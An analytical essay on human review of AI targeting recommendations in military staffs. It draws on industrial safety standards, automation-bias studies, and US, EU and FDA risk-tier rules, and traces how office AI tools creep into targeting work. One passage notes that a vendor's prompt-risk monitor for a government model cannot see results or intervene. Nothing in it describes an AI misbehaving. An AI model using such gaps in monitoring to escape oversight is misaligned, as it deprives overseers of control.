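The process industries, such as refineries and chemical works, have had to quantify how much human barriers reduce risk for decades. Their main standard, IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses safety integrity levels, each of which corresponds to a range of risk reduction factors. In the IEC (2003) edition, a protective function at level 1 reduces a risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and each of the three higher levels multiplies that range by ten. The reviewer with independent sources reduces the risk by a factor of 5, which falls short of level 1.

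The ordinary control system that keeps the plant running is separate from these protective functions. Unless it was built to the standard, engineers cannot claim a risk reduction factor of 10 or more for it, however well it has worked. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, notes that British guidance counts operators' actions as part of this system, so the limit covers them too. Chambers, who worked for the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also complains that the standard mentions human factors but gives little or no help with them.

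An alarm that prompts a person to act is treated similarly. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* tells inspectors to treat this arrangement as a low-integrity function if the plant's operating company claims that it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. If the company claims more, it has to produce more evidence, because the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together become a safety instrumented system that has to meet the full standard. The IEC has replaced its 2003 text of the standard, but the HSE guidance, which relies on the 2017 British edition, keeps the threshold at 10.

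The limit is usually based on an operator failing to take the right action one time in ten. According to other HSE guidance, one in a hundred may be achievable if the plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work. An illustrative annex in BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), the British edition of another part of the standard, gives wider ranges of failure, from one time in ten thousand to one in a hundred for trained people without stress, and from half the time to every time for people under stress. An officer with four minutes to decide falls in the second range, which gives a risk reduction factor of at most 2.

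The same annex works through an example in which a chemical reactor loses its cooling water, which the engineers expect once in ten years. If the steam that heats the reactor stays on, the pressure could burst a column and start a fire. An alarm tells an operator to shut off the steam. The engineers count this as reducing the risk by a factor of 10, because the alarm runs through a different controller from the automatic temperature control and an operator is always in the control room. They also count a factor of 10 each for the temperature control, the precautions against sparks and the limits on who may enter the area, and a factor of 100 for a relief valve. Together these measures reduce the risk by a factor of a million. If the operator did not respond, the other measures would still reduce it by a factor of 100,000.

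The officer in the invented case had no relief valve behind him.

According to Chambers, HSE gives a human barrier no credit when the operator has to use another barrier's equipment to stop the process, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or has other demands competing for his time. A reviewer who learns about a target only from the model's summary is like the operator who relies on the control system's sensor. *LOPA and Human Factors*, by the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, reports that some companies never count people as an independent barrier, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate.

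The 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot is an example of what can happen when safety relies on operators. An overfilled tank led to the huge explosion, and operators had both controlled the filling and carried out the checks meant to catch mistakes in it. In Chambers's account, tank filling since then has kept both human tasks but added a final electromechanical layer of protection.

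The comparison with plants probably overstates how well military reviewers catch errors. A plant operator hears an alarm and carries out a response he has practised. No alarm sounds when a summary merges two men into one, so the reviewer has to suspect the error before he can look for it. But the factor of 10 is the most that engineers may claim without more evidence, and some people do better. An analyst with two weeks and the original messages could well miss fewer than one error in ten.

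### How much time each recommendation gets

A reviewer can't use independent sources without time to open them. The average time is another simple calculation:

minutes per recommendation = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ number of recommendations

Ten reviewers who each spend a full eight-hour shift checking 1,000 recommendations have 4.8 minutes for each one. Reading the 300 short messages behind a summary, at ten seconds apiece, takes 50 minutes, so checking every summary in full would need about 104 reviewers. If the software links each named person to the two or three messages behind the claim, a reviewer might check those in 4 minutes, and ten people could just about manage. How much a staff can review therefore depends as much on how the tool presents its sources as on the size of the staff.

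A thousand targets a day is a realistic figure. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS News in March 2026 that the military was processing roughly that many potential targets daily in Iran and striking most of them. He said a human was still in the loop and the next strike could follow in under four hours. His figure was an outsider's estimate from the early weeks. The Pentagon's later total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days averages about 340 a day, which would give the same ten reviewers 14 minutes per target. Neither source gives the number of people who checked the targets, so outsiders can't work out how long each check took.

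An average time per target can also mislead, because staffs prepare some targets months in advance and have only minutes for others, such as a launcher that is about to move. More time helps only if somebody uses it to check the right thing. The school in Minab, for example, remained listed as a military site for years.

Unless the staff grows too, a tool that produces ten times as many recommendations leaves reviewers a tenth of the time for each. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs must work through the decision cycle. In a video quoted in MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Admiral Cooper presented speed as an advantage, saying that AI tools let leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

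### Twenty seconds and the Israeli denial

The shortest reported checks come from Gaza. *Lavender*, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of the same name that marked people as suspected militants. According to the article, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

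Checking the target's sex catches only errors in which the system has picked a woman. If the system has picked the wrong man, the check never catches the error, so the risk reduction factor for it is 1. Spending longer on the same check wouldn't have helped.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. If that is right, the analysts had the independent evidence that a reviewer needs. The two accounts differ on what reviewers looked at and for how long, and the military published no figures on how many proposed targets its analysts rejected.

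Lavender is not a language model, as Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap*, so its errors don't show how often Claude or a similar model errs. They argue that it set a precedent for error-prone predictions in targeting that now carries over to foundation models. The type of software matters less for review, because a person who checks only one fact in 20 seconds would miss a language model's mistakes just as easily.

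### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, also took up the adequacy of human approval at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and raises the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

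Oliverio, who covered the hearing, reported the witnesses' concern that a person with a button to approve a strike may lack the time and information to challenge the recommendation. Time and information are the difference between the reviewer who lets 10 errors through and the one who lets 35 through. But no witness on the list represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, which would have figures on how often reviewers reject a recommendation.

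A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June could produce figures on how many errors human reviewers catch. According to MeriTalk, his HALO Act would put a named human commander in charge of any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. It would also make the Pentagon keep records of how staff made decisions and selected targets, so that others could review them after an attack. If those records included rejected recommendations, investigators could estimate that number. Since the bill covers weapon systems, it would probably not apply to a language model that writes summaries at a headquarters.

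### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

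Officers who have had a half-day introduction to a new tool may well be in the middle group. But the study compared different people at one time and trained no one, so it can't establish that a short course makes a reviewer worse. Most participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with 558 participants in total. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one of the images again without its mark. They had to say which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave an answer that the researchers had chosen at random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Their confidence rose when the robot agreed and fell when it disagreed.

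This is close to a worst case for review, since participants had only a fading memory of an image and no way to check it. An officer with a drone feed and a telephone can check more. But the participants had formed their own view before they heard the advice, while an officer who reads the model's summary first has not.

In these experiments the advice was a single label, whereas a language model gives reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of advice from a language model. The 44 doctors who took part had already been trained in AI, including how to judge a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with a model's recommendations available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.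 Those doctors scored about 73 percent, against about 85 percent for those who saw only sound advice.

The doctors were professionals working on familiar material, so the trial is more relevant to an intelligence staff than a test on the general public. The trial was small, and a written case is simpler than a real patient. The doctors who were given bad advice still got most of the marks, so they can't have accepted everything they read.

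How the model presents its answer also affects how much people rely on it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), had 308 people answer questions using a model's responses. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the responses were right or wrong. When responses included sources, people relied less on wrong answers. This suggests that the readable reasoning Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend could make reviewers more trusting of errors unless it comes with sources.

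None of these experiments tested targeting staff on intercepts, so their numbers can't go straight into the formula. The experiments were also too short to measure how months of use affect a reviewer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect operators to hand more and more of their reasoning to the software and lose the ability to make complex assessments without it. Chambers raises the same difficulty about plant operators, since it is hard to establish that they stay as reliable as they were when first assessed.

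### The case for relying on reviewers

Even the summary-only reviewer in the illustration stops 15 wrong recommendations a day, so the review is worth keeping although it falls short of 40. Staff working without the model would also make errors. In the Pentagon's Maven figures, human analysts misidentified about one object in six.

A model that errs less often than analysts can still lead to more wrong targets, because it proposes more of them. Suppose that analysts working without a model are wrong about 8 percent of targets and the model is wrong about 5 percent. If the model proposes 1,000 targets a day, 35 errors get past a weak reviewer and 10 get past a good one. Analysts would make 80 errors in 1,000 targets, so delaying the tool would lead to more deaths if they could work that fast. But they couldn't, and if they produced 100 targets a day, they would make 8 errors, fewer than get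 past either reviewer.

The right comparison depends on whether the tool replaces strikes that would have happened anyway or makes additional ones possible. Supporters say the tools do both. A commander who uses the faster process to hit the same 100 targets with more checking benefits from the lower error rate. A commander who uses it to hit 1,000 targets should expect more dead civilians unless the error rate also falls by a factor of ten.

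Khlaaf and Myers West reject the human benchmark for another reason. They argue that a safety limit concerns the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, not how well a person would have done the same job. They point to autonomous driving, where critics say that comparisons with human drivers have served to excuse unreliable systems. This is a fair warning about relying on comparisons of average performance.

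Better design can improve a reviewer's odds of catching errors more cheaply than extra staff can. HSE's guidance on alarms calls for a display that puts the most important ones first, shows no more than an operator can act on, and leaves out matters that don't deserve attention. Linking the names in a summary to their source messages would serve the same purpose and give the reviewer who sees only the summary independent evidence where he needs it. Training helps most when it includes finding real errors, since the doctors' general instruction in judging AI did not protect them.

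### When review earns credit

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article for control engineers, says that before a plant counts an operator as a barrier, it must show that the operator is independent of whoever caused the problem, has enough time, follows a clear written procedure and can do the job reliably when tested. Chambers adds that the barrier must be complete, because plants often count a person who can detect a hazard but cannot act on it. All five conditions also apply to a targeting staff.

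| Condition | In a plant | In a targeting staff |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The operator did not cause the fault, and his alarm doesn't rely on the equipment that failed | The reviewer did not prompt the model and checks its claims against original messages or another source |
| Time | He can finish before the process becomes dangerous | A proper check fits into the minutes available, on the busiest day as well as on average |
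| Completeness | He can detect the hazard, decide what to do and do it | The reviewer can stop or delay the strike, without needing to prove that the model is wrong |
| Procedure | He has a simple written response and has practised it | The reviewer has a list of facts to confirm, such as identity and the age of the intelligence |
| Evidence | Tests and records support the failure rate that the plant claims | Trials with planted errors measure the catch rate, and the staff repeats them after changes to the model or the team |

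A staff that met all five conditions could reasonably claim that its reviewers reduce risk by a factor of 10, the figure engineers allow a plant operator, if its trials supported it. A staff that had never measured its reviewers' performance would have no good basis for any particular figure. It would be safer to assume a factor close to 1, so most of the evidence for safety would have to come from testing the model itself.

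The credit given to a human reviewer also has to be specific to a type of error. The officer in the invented case had a drone feed, so if the model had named a house that had burned down the year before, he would have seen the ruin and stopped the strike. But the feed gave him little chance of catching a mix-up between two men of about the same age. He would have scored well in a trial that planted only wrong buildings, and that trial would not have tested whether he could catch merged identities.

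## How risk-tier schemes sort advisory uses

Trials with planted errors take time and people, and a headquarters that uses language models for 200 different tasks can't run one for each. Governments usually handle this by sorting uses into risk tiers. An official takes a description of a use, such as "summarises intercepted messages for an operations staff", and applies a test to it, for instance whether anyone will base an important decision on the output. The result determines the tier, and each tier carries a fixed set of duties, such as testing, monitoring or senior approval. MIL-STD-882E also matches safety work to danger, but its engineers start from a hazard they have found, while a tier scheme relies on a description that often comes from the office that wants the tool.

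The argument for tiers is that assurance effort is scarce and should go mostly to the uses where errors would do the most harm. The 3,000 or so tests needed to show that a summariser rarely merges two people would take 100 working days if testers could prepare 30 sets of intercepts a day. Spread evenly over 200 tasks, the same effort would allow 15 tests each, and 15 tests without an error would show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 18 percent. The program that drafts travel orders would get as many tests as the one that finds houses. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office known as M-25-21, gives the same reason for keeping risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk". The argument holds only if uses are sorted correctly, because a dangerous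 use placed in the bottom tier by mistake may get no tests at all.

### The 2024 framework for national security

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set risk tiers for military and intelligence uses of AI. It covered AI in national security systems, which by law include systems used for intelligence or for commanding forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and classified systems. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against a list of prohibited uses and a definition of "high-impact" ones.

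Many of the prohibitions concerned political abuse, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. A few set conditions on advisory output instead of banning it. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to identify whether noncombatants were present, only if it rigorously tested and assured the system within well-defined uses throughout its life and had trained people responsible for such estimates oversee it. That comes close to requiring safety assurance for software that only supplies a number. An American staff would have needed evidence of this testing and assurance before using the Israeli algorithm that counts people by their phones.

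Agencies also could not distribute intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless a warning told the reader so. In the invented case, the paragraph about the missile commander would have broken this rule if no analyst had contributed to it and it reached the officer without a warning. A warning would have satisfied the rule and might have made the officer more careful, but it would not have revealed the merged identities.

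A use was high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights or safety, among other things. Agencies also had to presume that a use was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of certain listed activities. One of these was classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist or other national security threat "in order to inform" decisions that could affect the person's safety. The word "inform" shows that the drafters meant to include advice.

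The framework did not list target ranking as a high-impact activity. A tool that ranked buildings as targets would have counted as high-impact only under the general definition, so its users could have argued about whether the ranking was a principal basis for the strikes. The framework left AI in weapon systems to Directive 3000.09, and its drafters may have expected the directive to cover targeting too. Department heads could add their own categories.

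For a high-impact use, the agency had to assess the risks before anyone relied on the system. The assessment included how the system could fail, how the agency would measure and limit errors, and whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency then had to test the system in a realistic context, and could not use it unless the tests confirmed that it would work as intended with its risks sufficiently reduced. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it for its planned use. Agencies also had to train operators in how the system was likely to fail, take steps against automation bias and keep monitoring the system.

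An office that did all this would have had to consider how often the summariser named the wrong man. But the framework set no maximum error rate and let the agency decide what "sufficiently" meant. The agency's chief AI officer could also waive any duty for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the yearly total.

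The White House rescinded the framework in June 2026 through NSPM-11, in which it blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Agencies had 180 days to start applying the duties, so these took effect around April 2025 and were still formally in force on 28 February 2026, when American forces began striking targets that Maven had recommended. Public accounts of the campaign do not show whether the Pentagon had classed those recommendations as high-impact or had waived the duties.

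The administration's complaint about bureaucracy is partly fair, because a written assessment, an independent evaluation and a senior sign-off for each use would take weeks, even for uses that turned out to be harmless. According to a Small Wars Journal commentary, the new memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability but dropped the layers of review before deployment. The hypothetical officer would therefore still be accountable for the strike, but without the evaluation most likely to have found the fault.

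### "Principal basis" in the civilian rules

M-25-21 applies to most federal agencies, including the military departments. Its predecessor, as the Federation of American Scientists explains, had separate designations for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. The 2025 memorandum combines them into one high-impact tier. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of several interests, including human health and safety.

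OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and that risks count even if "the AI merely informs the decision or action". A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the result. Calling a tool "decision support" therefore doesn't affect its tier, but showing that people decide mainly on other grounds does.

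The memorandum doesn't define "principal", so its meaning is open to argument. In the invented case, nobody would have looked at that house without the model's paragraph, so the paragraph seems to be a principal basis for the strike. The officer could reply that the drone feed was the deciding evidence. When several programs work in sequence, their owners can more easily argue that their own tool's output wasn't the principal basis. The translator's owner can point to the summary, the summariser's owner to the target entry, and the target database's owner to the ranking. The strike could then rest entirely on AI output even though none of the tools counted as high-impact. Asking whether a different output would probably have changed the decision would close this gap, because a mistake in any of the four programs could send a missile to the wrong house.

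The duties for high-impact uses resemble those of the 2024 framework. Agencies must test the tool before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. A reviewer within the agency who had no part in development must check the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that can't inspect a commercial model must still test it, which it can do by querying the service and observing the outputs. Agencies must also stop using a tool that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt from the duties if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the officer can waive individual duties in other cases.

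M-25-21 doesn't cover the summariser, because it excludes AI used as part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules for their other systems either. A civilian agency must presume that using AI to translate an interview is high-impact if the interview directly informs its decision, for example about somebody's benefits, but the memorandum places no such duty on an army that uses AI to translate a phone call before a strike.

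The previous memorandum had the same exclusion because, according to OMB (2024), the president had ordered a separate national security memorandum that would require "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices". The 2024 framework set out those practices. The exclusion made sense while both schemes were in force, but it remained when the administration rescinded the one for national security.

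The replacement policy that NSPM-11 ordered was due by 3 September 2026. The government does not appear to have published it by early December, but may have issued it without making it public. A later memorandum on the same systems, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, sets up cybersecurity governance and does not supply the replacement policy. NSPM-11 also ordered a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance within 120 days, but its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and a summariser could meet all three aims and still mistake two men for one person.

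Some of the duties might reach the Pentagon's suppliers another way, through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, predicts that officials will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. These could include a measured rate of false identifications, but only if the officials writing the contracts think to ask for it.

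If the new policy does copy the civilian tiers, an intercept summary would be high-impact whenever a staff relies mainly on it to locate a target. Testing and independent review could carry over, but some other duties could not, since a person on a target list can't appeal.

### Sorting models by size

Some rules sort models largely without regard to their uses. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues criticise the best-known American example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Policymakers worried that very capable models could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

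According to the paper, this focus left out intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), where armed forces already use AI and mistakes already kill civilians. Almost no model in 2024 exceeded the reporting threshold, so the threshold effectively exempted the military's foundation models. Developers had also matched the abilities of large models with much less computing, and a small model trained for one military task can do it better than a large general one.

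The count of models is out of date because developers have since trained larger ones, but the argument about small models still holds. A translation model that runs on a laptop can confuse two words, and that error can lead to a strike. No plausible threshold based on computing power would cover such a model. Even when a large model exceeds the threshold, a report on its size and its ability to assist weapons makers would not show how well it tells apart two people in a set of intercepts.

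The criticism fits these thresholds better than it fits American policy as a whole, because the 2024 framework covered some intelligence uses whatever the size of the model. The paper is mainly about proliferation. It warns that personal data inside commercial models could help adversaries find and watch people, and suggests separating military AI from commercial models. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that models built only for military use would still be inaccurate. A staff that followed their advice would therefore still need a way to decide how much testing its summariser requires.

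### The European exception for preparatory work

Article 6(3) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act comes close to exempting advisory software. The act lists high-risk uses in areas such as policing, migration and hiring. A system on the list can stay out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It can qualify by performing only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, or by performing a task that prepares for somebody else's assessment. A listed system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk tier.

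The act's preamble gives searching, text and speech processing, and translating initial documents as examples of preparatory work. The reasoning is that the software has little influence because an assessor will examine the material afterwards. That holds when the assessor reads the original documents, but not when they rely on the translation because they don't know the language, as with the Israeli intercept in which "payment" was mistranslated as part of a grenade launcher.

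Applied to targeting, the exception for preparatory tasks would probably put translation and much of the summarising in the lower tier. Errors introduced in these early steps are the hardest for a later reader to see. "Preparatory" describes when a task happens, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake in it can do.

The EU AI Act's risk tiers don't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble describes public international law as the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law governs the strike, but any limits on the error rate of the software behind it are left to national policy. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army has to follow the act only for the hospitals.

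### The exemption for doctors' software

American medical law offers the best precedent for a real exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software outside the definition does not need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), it has to meet all four of these conditions:

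1. Its makers do not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. They intend it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. They intend it to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
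4. They intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Congress wrote these conditions, and the FDA interprets them in non-binding guidance. Under the first, a program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a recommended diagnosis. If it also analyses the scan, it is a device. Under the third, software may enhance or influence a decision but not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The FDA used to be wary of software that offers only one recommendation. It now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

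The fourth condition makes this exemption more than a general claim that a human decides. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, the patients it suits, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and anything known or unknown that bears on the recommendation. For example, a doctor who learns that the software had no record of a patient's kidney function knows to check it.

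The FDA's 2022 guidance also denied the exemption to any software meant for time-critical decisions. Critics objected that the statute contained no such rule. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers time pressure under the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation independently. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and could regard many health care settings as time-critical. In the guidance's example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may go without enforcement, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours remains a device.

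### Whether targeting could meet the conditions

If adapted to targeting, the first condition would exclude any tool that works directly on drone video or intercepted calls. It would allow one that summarises analysts' reports, much as the medical program may summarise a radiologist's findings. The summariser in the invented case read the intercepts themselves, so it would fail this condition. So would a ranking program that takes detections straight from image-recognition software.

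The second condition is harder to apply to military use. The FDA expects general medical information to be accurate, reliable, independently verified and free of material omissions. Intelligence rarely meets that description, and an enemy who suspects that a phone call is being monitored may plant false information in it. The third condition is easy to apply, because the officer is a trained professional and the model only recommends.

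The outcome then depends on the fourth condition, independent review. A staff with two weeks, the original messages and a summary that links each claim to its source could meet it, but the staff with four minutes could not. Ten reviewers facing 1,000 targets a day might just manage if they opened only the two or three messages behind each name. A ranking would be harder to review, because the reviewer would need to know why a weak entry ranked above a strong one and which entries the program left out.

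This leaves a narrow group of tools that could deserve an exemption. They would work on finished reports, show their sources and gaps, and serve staffs who have time to check them. These tools would save less time than their makers usually promise, because much of that saving comes from not reading the original reports. MIL-STD-882E would still require testing such a tool if a mistake in its output could lead to a death.

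A military scheme also has reasons to be stricter than the FDA. A patient can mention an allergy, ask for a second opinion or come back when the treatment fails, so a doctor often discovers a mistake. The man in the wrong house can't correct the file, and the staff may never learn that it was false. The statutory test also depends on what the makers intend rather than what users do. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial could read each case for themselves, yet faulty recommendations still lowered their scores. A military version of the fourth condition would need to include a measured rate at which users catch errors.

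The FDA's approach has one advantage over the American government's own tiers, which is that it gives developers who want to avoid device regulation a commercial reason to build software that shows its sources. If the Pentagon set lighter requirements for summarisers that link every named person to the original messages, suppliers would probably add the links.

### Three uses under the tests

The table applies each scheme to an email program for a logistics office, the intercept summariser and a program that ranks targets. The European and medical columns are hypothetical, since neither scheme covers military targeting.

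| Use | 2024 framework (rescinded) | M-25-21 | EU exception, if it covered armies | FDA conditions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting logistics emails | Not high-impact | Covered if the system is routine and unclassified; not high-impact, so no special duties | Not on the high-risk list | Not needed, because nobody decides about a person or target |
| Summarising intercepts | High-impact if a principal basis for a decision, or if the summaries help classify someone as a threat; AI-only reports need a warning | Outside its scope | Probably preparatory, unless the tool profiles people | Fails on raw intercepts; might pass on finished reports, with links and enough time |
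| Ranking targets | High-impact if a principal basis for strikes; casualty estimates need testing and assurance | Outside its scope | Probably high-risk, because the ranking shapes the outcome | Fails if it uses sensor data, if time is short or if staff can't review the ranking |

M-25-21, the only one of the American schemes still in force, applies only to the email program. It excludes national security systems, but under the law behind that exclusion, a system that does routine administrative work such as payroll or logistics does not count as one merely because it supports a mission. The email program, the least dangerous of the three uses, is therefore the only one that gets an official determination of its tier, although the other two could lead to a death.

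The summariser's tier could depend on one sentence in a form. If a staff officer wrote that it "helps analysts manage a large volume of messages", an official who read only that would probably put it in the bottom tier under either American test. If the officer wrote, just as accurately, that it "identifies where named enemy commanders sleep", the same official would probably class it as high-impact. The wording would matter less if the officer had to state what would happen if the output were wrong, and who would notice. The tool should also be sorted again when staff change how they use it.

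Officials who assign the tiers may have a reason to choose a lower one. Under the 2024 framework, agencies reviewed their own uses, and the chief AI officers who oversaw the process also had to remove barriers to adopting AI. M-25-21 also tells these officers to promote their agencies' AI goals. If an official decides that a use M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact is not, the official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer. The budget office can ask for the explanation, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. Officials do not have to provide this explanation when they put an unlisted use in the bottom tier.

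Medical developers also make the first judgement about their own software, but the FDA can disagree and treat the product as an unapproved device. A command could get some of the benefit of that review by having an outside safety office re-sort a random sample of its uses. If the command had placed 190 of its 200 uses in the bottom tier, and the office found that 2 of 20 sampled from that tier belonged higher, the command could estimate that about 19 of the 190 were in the wrong tier.

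## How office tools become operational tools

Re-examining a sample of uses would also reveal tools whose purpose has changed since an official assigned their tier. Mission creep is the gradual spread of a tool to uses more consequential than those its assessors considered. Language models are especially prone to it because one that summarizes meeting minutes can also summarize intercepted calls without new code.

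### From meeting minutes to a target file

Suppose that the summariser in the invented case began as an office assistant. The headquarters approves it for general use, and staff use it to draft letters and fill in travel forms. At this point, the check is a security authorisation of the environment where the model runs. The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Level 5 as the highest grade for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. A system can earn that grade even if its model confuses people who share a surname. Because the authorisation covers the environment, using the model for a new task does not by itself reopen it.

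Next, the tool gains access to operational data. An administrator connects it to a folder of intelligence reports, or a supplier installs a version on a classified network. Security officers decide whether the system and its users may hold that material. Because their job is to prevent leaks, they can approve a secure summariser without asking what staff will do with its answers.

Then an analyst who has used the tool for meeting minutes pastes in a week of translated calls because she has 300 to read. A tier scheme should catch the new use, but it relies on her to report it, and she hasn't bought or installed anything that would remind her to. The supplier probably can't detect the change either. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic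 cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A request to summarise phone calls would probably score low anyway.

Her summaries are good, so the targeting staff ask for a daily copy. Someone pastes a sentence from one of them into a target entry, and the tool's output is now part of an operational workflow. Under the military safety standard, developers should reconsider a program when they connect it to other systems, but copying and pasting text does not create such a connection. The pasted sentence also loses any sign that a model wrote it.

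Finally, the staff come to depend on the tool. They prepare more files a day than before, the commander plans around the higher number, and nobody replaces two linguists who leave. A week-long exercise without the tool would show how much the staff rely on it, but commanders have little reason to order one while the files look good, and they can't spare the week during a campaign.

The model itself may stay the same as its use changes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the Pentagon test the security of each new Claude model and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real applications before it goes into operational use. An old model put to a new use may not be evaluated again. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worried instead that Claude would degrade as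 Anthropic introduced new data. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot alter it.

### Task Force Lima, GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, set up Task Force Lima to study how generative AI could help the Defense Department and what risks it posed. The task force closed in December 2024, when the Pentagon announced an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run pilots. The cell's pilot areas ranged from human resources and procurement to command and control, so one office was responsible for trying out language models on both paperwork and operations.

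In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models meant to reach more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. According to Vincent, the ChatGPT version supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can set up custom versions for repeated tasks, such as travel forms.

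The portal's limit to unclassified data is a barrier to operational use, because intercepted calls do not belong there. But planning and logistics are closer to operations than travel forms are, and setting up a custom assistant for a new task does not require a purchase that someone else would review.

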